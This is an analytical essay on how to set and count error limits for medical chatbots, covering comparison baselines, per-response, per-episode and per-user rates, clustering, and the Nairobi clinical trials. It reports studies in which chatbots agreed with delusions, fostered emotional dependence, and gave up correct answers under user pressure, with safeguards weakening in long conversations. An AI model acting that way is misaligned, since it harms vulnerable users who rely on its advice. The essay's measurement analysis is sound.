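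Many people who use a chatbot at home could get other help, though the alternative is often assumed to be no care at all. Almost any product is acceptable by that comparison. In the NOHARM study, doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so a chatbot could give dangerous advice in a third of cases and still do better than no care. In England, anyone can use the free NHS 111 online symptom checker. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared it with general chatbots on ten invented cases. The checker flagged three emergencies on its opening page and asked 8 to 22 questions about each of the other cases, while ChatGPT asked one question across all ten. An English regulator should therefore compare a chatbot with this checker, which would be a harder test.

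Users of the same chatbot also differ in what they would do without it. In an invented example, 1,000 people want to know which painkiller they can take with warfarin. Without a chatbot, 300 would ask a pharmacist and get unsafe advice 1% of the time, and 700 would guess and be wrong 20% of the time, for a total of 143 unsafe decisions. If they all followed a chatbot that was wrong 5% of the time, the total would fall to 50, but unsafe decisions among the 300 who would have asked a pharmacist would rise from 3 to 15. The chatbot is clearly better overall, and its maker could reduce the harm to the smaller group by sending people to a pharmacist when one is available.

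The most defensible standard of comparison is therefore what each group of users would do without the product. Its serious weakness is that the alternative can change. If a health service closes its telephone line because chatbots are better than nothing, more people will have nothing else, and a worse chatbot will become acceptable by this standard. A regulator could prevent this by comparing chatbots with the care people are entitled to, even where that care is no longer available.

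### Using surveys to set a limit

Surveys can make a limit on error rates more legitimate. Developers now largely set their own performance targets, as Arvidsson and colleagues point out, while patients bear most of the risk. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer's policy on acceptable risk should already take patients' concerns into account. Surveying a random sample is a better way to learn those concerns than asking a few of the company's contacts.

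Surveys can also reveal disagreements that a company would miss if it consulted only doctors. Swedish physicians and the public wanted the same limit on needless referrals but different limits on missed emergencies. In the German survey, people who had been unemployed in the past ten years were more willing to accept an algorithm that wrongly judged applicants suitable for a job. Similarly, someone who lives two hours from a hospital may mind a needless referral more than someone who lives next door.

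Respondents can say what error rate they would accept, but they can't judge whether it is safe, because they have no way of knowing what happens to the people whose emergencies the AI misses. They often don't know how accurate the systems are either. Of the Germans, 61% overestimated the accuracy of a widely used algorithm for predicting repeat offences. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 36% of respondents expected AI to make fewer errors than doctors, 29% expected doctors to make fewer and 35% were undecided. The three grounds for an error limit that laboratory specialists agreed on in Milan also do not include public preference. A company that let its AI miss 5% of chest pain emergencies could cite the Swedish physicians in support, but it would still have to find out how many of the missed patients came back in time for treatment.

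## Counting errors per response, per episode and per user

The Swedish survey asked how many of 100 emergencies an AI may miss, counting each patient with chest pain once. A chatbot user may return to it hundreds of times a year, so a limit that sounds strict for one answer can leave a regular user with a considerable risk. That risk depends on how often people use the product and which users get the errors.

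### From one response to a year of use

Suppose that each response is unsafe with probability p, and that an unsafe response makes the next one neither more nor less likely to be unsafe. The chance that n responses in a row are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ, as with the clean runs of prescription renewals in Utah. The chance that a user gets at least one unsafe response is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1 response in 10,000 is unsafe and a user gets 1,000 responses in a year, or about three a day, the chance of getting at least one unsafe response that year is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 9.5%. The table gives the yearly risk for other rates and amounts of use.

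| Unsafe responses | 10 responses a year | 100 responses | 1,000 responses | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If a user gets 1,000 responses a year, keeping their yearly risk of an error at 1% requires an error rate of about 1 in 100,000 responses. Rates this low are hard to measure. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) notes that a model may give an unsafe answer to a particular question once in a million attempts, so asking the question ten times in a test will almost never reveal the problem.

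Estimating the total number of unsafe responses is simpler. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of responses. If a million people each get 1,000 responses in a year and 1 in 10,000 is unsafe, they will get about 100,000 unsafe responses. This total doesn't depend on whether the errors are independent, but the number of people who get at least one does.

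The number of users who get at least one unsafe response could range from 100 to 100,000 out of a million. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on safety in long conversations, uses the union bound, under which the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate chances. With 1,000 responses per user and a 1 in 10,000 chance that each is unsafe, that sum is 10%, so at most 100,000 users would be affected. The minimum occurs if all the unsafe responses go to the same 100 users (0.01%), who get no safe ones.

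### When a few users get most of the errors

Suppose all the errors go to 1% of users, and 1 in 100 of the responses they get is unsafe. The overall rate is still 1 in 10,000.

| Who gets the 100,000 unsafe responses | Users affected | Unsafe responses for each |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, at random | About 95,000 (9.5%) | About 1 |
| 1% of users | About 10,000 (1%) | About 10 |
| 0.01% of users | 100 (0.01%) | 1,000 |

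Fewer people are affected in the second row than in the first, but the outcome isn't necessarily better. If the errors are wrong answers about painkillers, each may carry roughly the same risk of a bleed, and total harm could be similar in both rows. If the errors are replies that agree with a delusion, ten to the same person may do far more than ten times the damage of one. The published rate would also be badly misleading for the people in the 1%, who are almost certain to get an unsafe response within the year.

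Tests with simulated users suggest that errors cluster by type of user. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, had a language model play 30 types of user in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Each type combined one of five psychological vulnerabilities, such as mania or insecure attachment, with a goal, such as getting reassurance or help with a risky plan. A second model scored the replies for concerning behaviour from 1 to 10. Scores were highest when the simulated user had psychosis or mania and lowest for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Psychologically healthy simulated users with the same goals got significantly less concerning replies.

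A chatbot's failure rate can also depend on how the user reacts to it. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test with simulated teenagers, chatbots encouraged or allowed emotional dependence more often when the teenager declined help. The failure rate rose by 17.6 percentage points, and it rose for 17 of the 18 chatbots. With added instructions written for teenage users, it rose by only 1.6 points. The instructions helped much less when a teenager objected to a chatbot's refusal to diagnose a mental illness. In that case, the failure rate rose by 9.9 points with the instructions and 11.8 without them.

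Neither test shows how many real users get most of the errors. Weilnhammer and colleagues told the simulated users to provoke failures, which most real people don't try to do. However, both tests suggest that a person who gets one unsafe reply is more likely than average to get another, because that person still has the traits that led to the first.

### Errors that increase as a conversation continues

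The formula also requires the error rate to stay the same from one response to the next. In *TAF-MED* (2026), a test of 4,000 conversations in which users said they intended to treat themselves, the rate changed a great deal:

| Measure | Unsafe |
|---|---|
| First response | 26.4% |
| Second response | 63.0% |
| Third response | 53.1% |
| At least one of the three | 71.6% |

Applying the formula to the first response's failure rate predicts that 60% of conversations contain an unsafe response, but this leaves out the rise in failures after the first response. Using all three rates and treating them as independent predicts 87%, but the failures tended to occur in the same conversations.

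The ranking of models can change too. A buyer who tested only opening questions would have picked Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave unsafe first responses 25.8% of the time, against 33.8% for GPT-5.4 Mini. But among conversations where the first response was safe, Gemini later gave an unsafe one in 96.2%, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

Pressure from the user may be one cause. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) found that models became less likely to keep their first answer when users kept raising alternatives, and worse at recognizing the correct answer when a user suggested it. ChatGPT's safeguards can also weaken in long conversations, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025).

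Two people who get the same number of responses can face very different risks. Suppose a chatbot gives an unsafe response 1 time in 10,000 during the first ten replies of a conversation and 1 time in 1,000 after that. Someone who has 100 conversations of ten replies in a year has a 9.5% chance of getting at least one unsafe response, compared with about 60% for someone who has ten conversations of 100 replies.

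### The same wrong answer for everyone

Errors can cluster by question as well as by user. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. On average, the models chose a wrong answer that could plausibly cause meaningful harm on 12.0% of questions. On each of the 15 worst questions, between 18 and 33 of the 34 models did so (52.9% to 97.1%). Those 15 questions made up 7.5% of the test and accounted for at least a third of these errors.

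Asking the same model again wouldn't have helped much, since taking the most common of several answers changed average results by less than one percentage point. When three models voted, all three chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions. A patient who checks one chatbot's answer with another may therefore get false confirmation.

Suppose a chatbot is always wrong about whether one herbal remedy is safe with warfarin, and makes no other mistakes. If 100,000 of its million users ask about the remedy once a year, the overall rate is again 1 in 10,000. All 100,000 get the wrong answer, so the share of users affected reaches the 10% maximum. A test of 10,000 randomly chosen responses would have a 37% chance of missing the fault.

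A fault that makes a model repeatedly get the same question wrong can harm many people before anyone notices, especially if an update introduces it. Such faults are also the easiest to repair, because one correction protects everyone who asks later. Developers should therefore report how many of their models' errors come from the same few questions. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 is more worrying if the errors come from a known fault that the developer hasn't fixed than if they are scattered and unpredictable.

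### Severity and harmless traffic

Different definitions of an error produce different rates from the same answers. In the radiology test, the models without reference material were wrong on 26.5% of questions. The 12.0% rate includes only wrong answers that could plausibly lead to harm, delay or serious mismanagement. A stricter definition, limited to answers that directly supported an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation, gave 1.8%. Higher accuracy didn't always mean fewer high-risk errors. A system that searched for references in several steps was more accurate than one that searched once (78.1% against 76.0%) but made slightly more high-risk errors (10.3% against 9.6%).

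*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* estimated incidents under three definitions: harmful responses only, harmful responses plus failures to refuse, and both of these plus gibberish. GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.1% of the time, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse 14.1% of the time. The comparison between the two models therefore depends on whether gibberish counts as a failure. For a user on warfarin, gibberish is probably the safest of these failures, because nobody can act on it.

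Harmless traffic can also lower an error rate without making anyone safer. Suppose 1 in 20 of a general assistant's answers is about medicines, 1 in 100 of those is unsafe, and all its answers on other subjects are harmless. Its overall error rate is 1 in 2,000. If the company then adds a recipe feature that doubles total traffic, the rate drops to 1 in 4,000, even though the medical answers haven't changed. Counting only relevant requests avoids this, but somebody has to decide which requests are relevant.

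Tests made up of hard cases, such as OpenAI's mental health tests, have the opposite bias. Counts from real traffic still depend on whether you count messages or users. OpenAI found signs of suicidal thinking in a smaller share of messages than of weekly users.

### Whether anyone acts on the error

Users don't act on every unsafe response. In 2024, Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, added a language model to its electronic records to comment on what clinicians wrote. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 patient encounters from July to September 2024. The model gave an actively harmful recommendation in 115 of them (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final record.

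Clinicians kept about four in ten of the harmful recommendations out of the record, so the rate measured there was 4.6% rather than 7.8%. The tool also helped clinicians fully remove a risk from their initial notes in 118 encounters. A count of harmful recommendations would leave out both effects.

### Errors per visit in Nairobi

Penda then redesigned the tool and measured its effect on whole visits. The new version, AI Consult, ran on GPT-4o and checked the record whenever a clinician finished an important part of it. A green mark meant no concern, a yellow one came with advice, and a red one opened a warning. Clinicians had to acknowledge the warning but still made every decision.

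In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given about half of the clinicians at each clinic access to AI Consult. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had it, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table shows how much less often clinicians with AI Consult made a clinically important error during the study's main period.

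| Type of error | Relative reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% |

The researchers calculated that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits. Together with the 12.7% reduction, this implies that clinicians still made a treatment error in roughly 49% of visits with the tool, compared with 57% without it. A hospital that required an error rate below 5% would reject care with or without the tool, while a regulator that required only an improvement on current care would accept the tool.

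The visit is a useful unit here because the tool produced 155,450 responses over 20,589 visits, or about 7.5 per visit. If each response had independently had a 1% chance of being unsafe, about 7% of visits would have contained at least one unsafe response. That figure wouldn't show whether the clinician followed the bad advice, or how many mistakes the other responses prevented. The physicians' ratings cover the combined result of these effects, including cases in which the tool should have warned the clinician but didn't.

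The ratings have weaknesses too. The physicians worked only from records, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write longer notes, so some of the improvement in history-taking may come from clinicians writing down questions they would have asked anyway. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, also paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

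The study found no clear difference in how patients felt. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study. None described advice from the tool that caused harm, although one concerned an infant who died after the tool recommended giving oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw the warnings.

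### Treatment failures per patient

A later trial at Penda, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patient outcomes more carefully. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Researchers phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days and counted a treatment failure if a patient came back with the same problem, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

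Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool (plausible range 13 fewer to one more). The difference was not statistically significant.

In the same trial, experts reviewed 1,000 responses that had come with a red alert and judged 42 (4.2%) at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. They also reviewed 2,000 visits and more often found an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the AI group. Patients in both groups did about equally well. All three results are probably correct, but people who want to approve AI Consult and people who want to reject it could each find support in one of them.

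Measuring patient outcomes takes large samples. The researchers would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in rare events such as deaths. They also had to allow for clustering, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. They planned for a design effect of 1.5, so 9,000 patients would provide about as much information as 6,000 independent ones.

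The same correction applies to chatbots, and it could be much larger. Suppose a company reviews 10,000 responses, 100 from each of 100 users, and finds none unsafe. If the responses were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the true rate at 0.03%. The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of responses per user and ρ measures how similar one user's results are, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so the 10,000 responses are equivalent to only about 900 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to roughly 0.3%.

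### Per demand, per hour and per patient-year

Safety engineers have long used two units. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has one measure for systems that rarely have to act and another for systems that work all the time. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* gives the protection system that responds when a chemical plant's controls fail as an example of the first kind, and furnace burner controls and aircraft electronic flight controls as examples of the second.

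For systems that rarely act, the standard limits the average probability of a dangerous failure each time someone needs the system. For the others, it limits dangerous failures per hour. The testing company Intertek (2026) lists the limits for the standard's four safety levels. At the lowest level, dangerous failures must stay below 1 in 10 demands for systems that rarely act and below one in 100,000 hours for continuous systems. At the highest level, the limits are 1 in 10,000 demands and one in 100 million hours. Since a year has 8,760 hours, the two scales roughly agree for a system that has to act once a year.

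Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that engineers can derive the failure limit per demand from how often the system has to act and how often they will accept a hazardous event. If a reactor overheats once in 10 years and the operator accepts an explosion once in 10,000 years, the shutdown system may fail in 1 of 1,000 demands.

A chatbot maker could do the same. Suppose it accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a user gets unsafe advice about a drug interaction. If people who take several drugs ask about interactions ten times a year, the limit is 1 unsafe answer in 10,000 such questions. For someone who asks 100 times a year, the limit would be 1 in 100,000. A companion chatbot that someone talks to for hours every evening is more like the furnace, so a limit per hour or per month of use would suit it better.

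Researchers face a similar choice in drug trials. They can report the share of patients who had a side effect, or the number of side effects per patient-year (one patient followed for one year). Suppose 10 of 100 patients on drug A have a bleed within a year, and 5 of 100 patients on drug B have one within three months. Drug B seems half as risky by the share of patients (5% against 10%), but twice as risky by patient-years (20 bleeds per 100 patient-years against 10). The second comparison is fairer because the patients on drug B were followed for less time.

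Rates per patient-year can mislead too. Suppose a drug gives 2% of patients a rash in the first week and never afterwards. In a trial of 1,000 people, the rate will be about 104 rashes per 100 patient-years if the trial lasts a week, and two if it lasts a year. The safe months dilute the rate, just as the safe answers from the recipe feature did.

Side-effect rates are also harder to estimate when patients leave a trial early or die of something else, because nobody can observe the side effects they might have had later. Rufibach, Beyersmann and colleagues (2024), in *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)*, assess the guidelines on estimating risks when patients' follow-up times differ. Chatbot companies would face a similar problem. If people stop using a chatbot after it gives them bad advice, the remaining users will be those who received good advice,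 and the error rate per active user may fall.

### The case for each unit

Counting errors per response is fast and inexpensive. A company can put the same 10,000 questions to two versions of a model overnight and see which gives more unsafe answers. Outsiders can compare different companies' products in the same way, without access to anyone's conversations. Testers can also measure reliability by repeating each question, as OpenAI did with its worst-at-k scores. The main weakness is that a random sample of responses doesn't reflect how any individual user experiences a chatbot.

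Counting by episode is closer to how people judge medical care. A doctor who first suspects a muscle strain, asks two more questions and then sends the patient to hospital has handled the case well. A chatbot conversation should likewise count as a success if the chatbot corrects itself before the user acts. It should count as an error if every reply is reasonable but none mentions the hospital, a failure that a count of unsafe responses could easily miss.

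The end of an episode is harder to define. A Penda visit ends when the patient leaves, but a person with back pain may close the chat, take a tablet, and return two days later with a stomach ache. If the company counts this as two episodes, the first may look like a success and the second like a new problem. A company could also lower its error rate per episode by splitting long conversations into many short episodes. A rule that joins all conversations about the same problem within, say, 14 days would prevent most of this, but the company would have to link a user's conversations.

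A count by user tells people what they want to know before relying on a product for a year. It is also the only one of the three that shows whether the same people are hurt repeatedly. Its main disadvantage, apart from the records it requires, is that it makes frequently used products look worse. If chatbot A gives 1 unsafe answer in 10,000 and each user gets 1,000 answers a year, a user has a 9.5% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer that year. If chatbot B gives 1 in 1,000 and each user gets ten answers a year, the chance is 1%. B appears almost ten times safer by this count, although each of its answers is ten times more likely to be unsafe.

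Chatbot A's users may well be better off. Suppose that without a chatbot, 1 in 100 of users' questions would lead to an unsafe decision. A user of chatbot A would make ten unsafe decisions a year without it, but gets an average of 0.1 unsafe answers a year with it. For a user of chatbot B, the figures are 0.1 unsafe decisions without it and 0.01 unsafe answers with it. Unless a limit on yearly risk accounts for the unsafe decisions a chatbot prevents, a company could meet the limit by making its chatbot less useful, so that people ask it fewer questions.

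### One medication chatbot, counted three ways

A hypothetical chatbot that answers questions about medicines shows how much the choice of unit can matter. It has a million users, each with ten episodes a year of five responses, for a total of 50 million responses. Graders estimate that 50,000 of these are unsafe. The unsafe responses usually come in pairs and occur in 25,000 episodes. The chatbot corrects itself in time in 5,000 of those episodes. The other 20,000 involve only 5,000 users, all of whom take at least five drugs.

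| What is counted | Number in a year | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses | 50,000 of 50 million | 0.1% |
| Episodes that end with unsafe advice | 20,000 of 10 million | 0.2% |
| Users with at least one such episode | 5,000 of 1 million | 0.5% |
| Users with at least one, among those on five or more drugs | 5,000 of 50,000 | 10% |

If the 20,000 episodes had been spread at random, about 2% of all users would have had one. Because they were clustered, only 0.5% did, and that overall figure hides a 10% risk in the group that most needs good advice.

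Each unit supports a different threshold. The rate per response is a good basis for comparing versions. If no more than 0.1% of the current version's responses to a set of questions are unsafe, the maker could refuse to release an update that exceeds that rate on the same questions. This rule stops the product from getting worse but doesn't show that 0.1% is acceptable.

A health service can compare the rate per episode with the rate for other care. Suppose outside graders find that pharmacists leave 0.3% of callers with unsafe advice about the same kinds of problem. The service could then set its threshold at 0.3%, and the chatbot would pass.

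The per-user figure can be used to limit each person's risk. If a regulator capped the yearly chance of being left with unsafe advice at 1% for any large group of users, the chatbot would meet the limit for users as a whole but not for people on five or more drugs. The maker could refer these people to a pharmacist, or reduce the chatbot's error rate until no more than 500 of them were left with unsafe advice each year.

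The current rate is 1 unsafe response in 1,000. The maker can't calculate how low this rate must be without knowing how the remaining errors would cluster. If each affected person still had four bad episodes, 1 in 10,000 would be low enough. If each had only one, the same number of errors would reach four times as many people, and the rate would have to be 1 in 40,000. To be certain of meeting the limit, the maker would have to assume the second case.

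The health service's threshold is the best basis for deciding whether to offer this chatbot at all, because it is based on the errors users are left with and a comparison with a real alternative. The regulator's limit should then determine who may use the chatbot without a pharmacist. The maker's own threshold is most useful between these decisions, since it can be checked after every update.

### What a per-user figure would require

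A company that wanted to publish yearly risk per user would have to link each person's conversations and know when they started and stopped using the product. Many people use a chatbot without logging in, share an account with their family or use several chatbots, so the records would be incomplete. To find groups at higher risk, the company would need users' ages, illnesses and medicines. To measure harm rather than unsafe advice, it would have to ask users what they did next or obtain their hospital records.

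Linked records of this kind could reveal a pregnancy, an addiction or suicidal thoughts. A hacker could steal them, and a court might order the company to hand them over. Removing names reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. Penda trains its clinicians to leave identifying details out of their notes, yet its data team still found possible identifying details in about 5 of every 10,000 notes. People who write to a chatbot have no such training and may mention their employer, their street or their children's names.

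OpenAI already links some conversations through safety summaries, which it keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious safety concerns. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the summaries and related training improved safe responses by 39% in tests where signs of suicide or self-harm emerged across several conversations. This linking directly benefits the user, so the intrusion is easier to justify than it would be if the company linked conversations only to collect statistics.

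A company could collect much less data by keeping only two counts for each account, the number of relevant responses and the number that an automated grader flagged as unsafe, and deleting them after a year. It could publish how many users had no flags, one flag, or more than ten. This would show how strongly errors cluster among users without anyone having to read a conversation.

False alarms would be a problem here too. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 safe responses, a user with 1,000 safe responses would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag. Most such users would appear to have received unsafe advice even if the chatbot never gave any. People would still have to read some of the conversations to correct for this.

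A panel of volunteers would be the least intrusive way to learn what happens to users. With their consent, independent researchers would read their health conversations for a year and phone them after any that seemed risky. The Nairobi trial lost contact with only about 1% of its patients, who had consented to follow-up. If none of 300 volunteers on five or more drugs were left with unsafe advice during the year, the researchers could rule out a yearly risk above 1% for people like them. People who are hiding an addiction or thinking about suicide may be less willing to volunteer, so the panel would probably underestimate the risk for some of the users most in danger.
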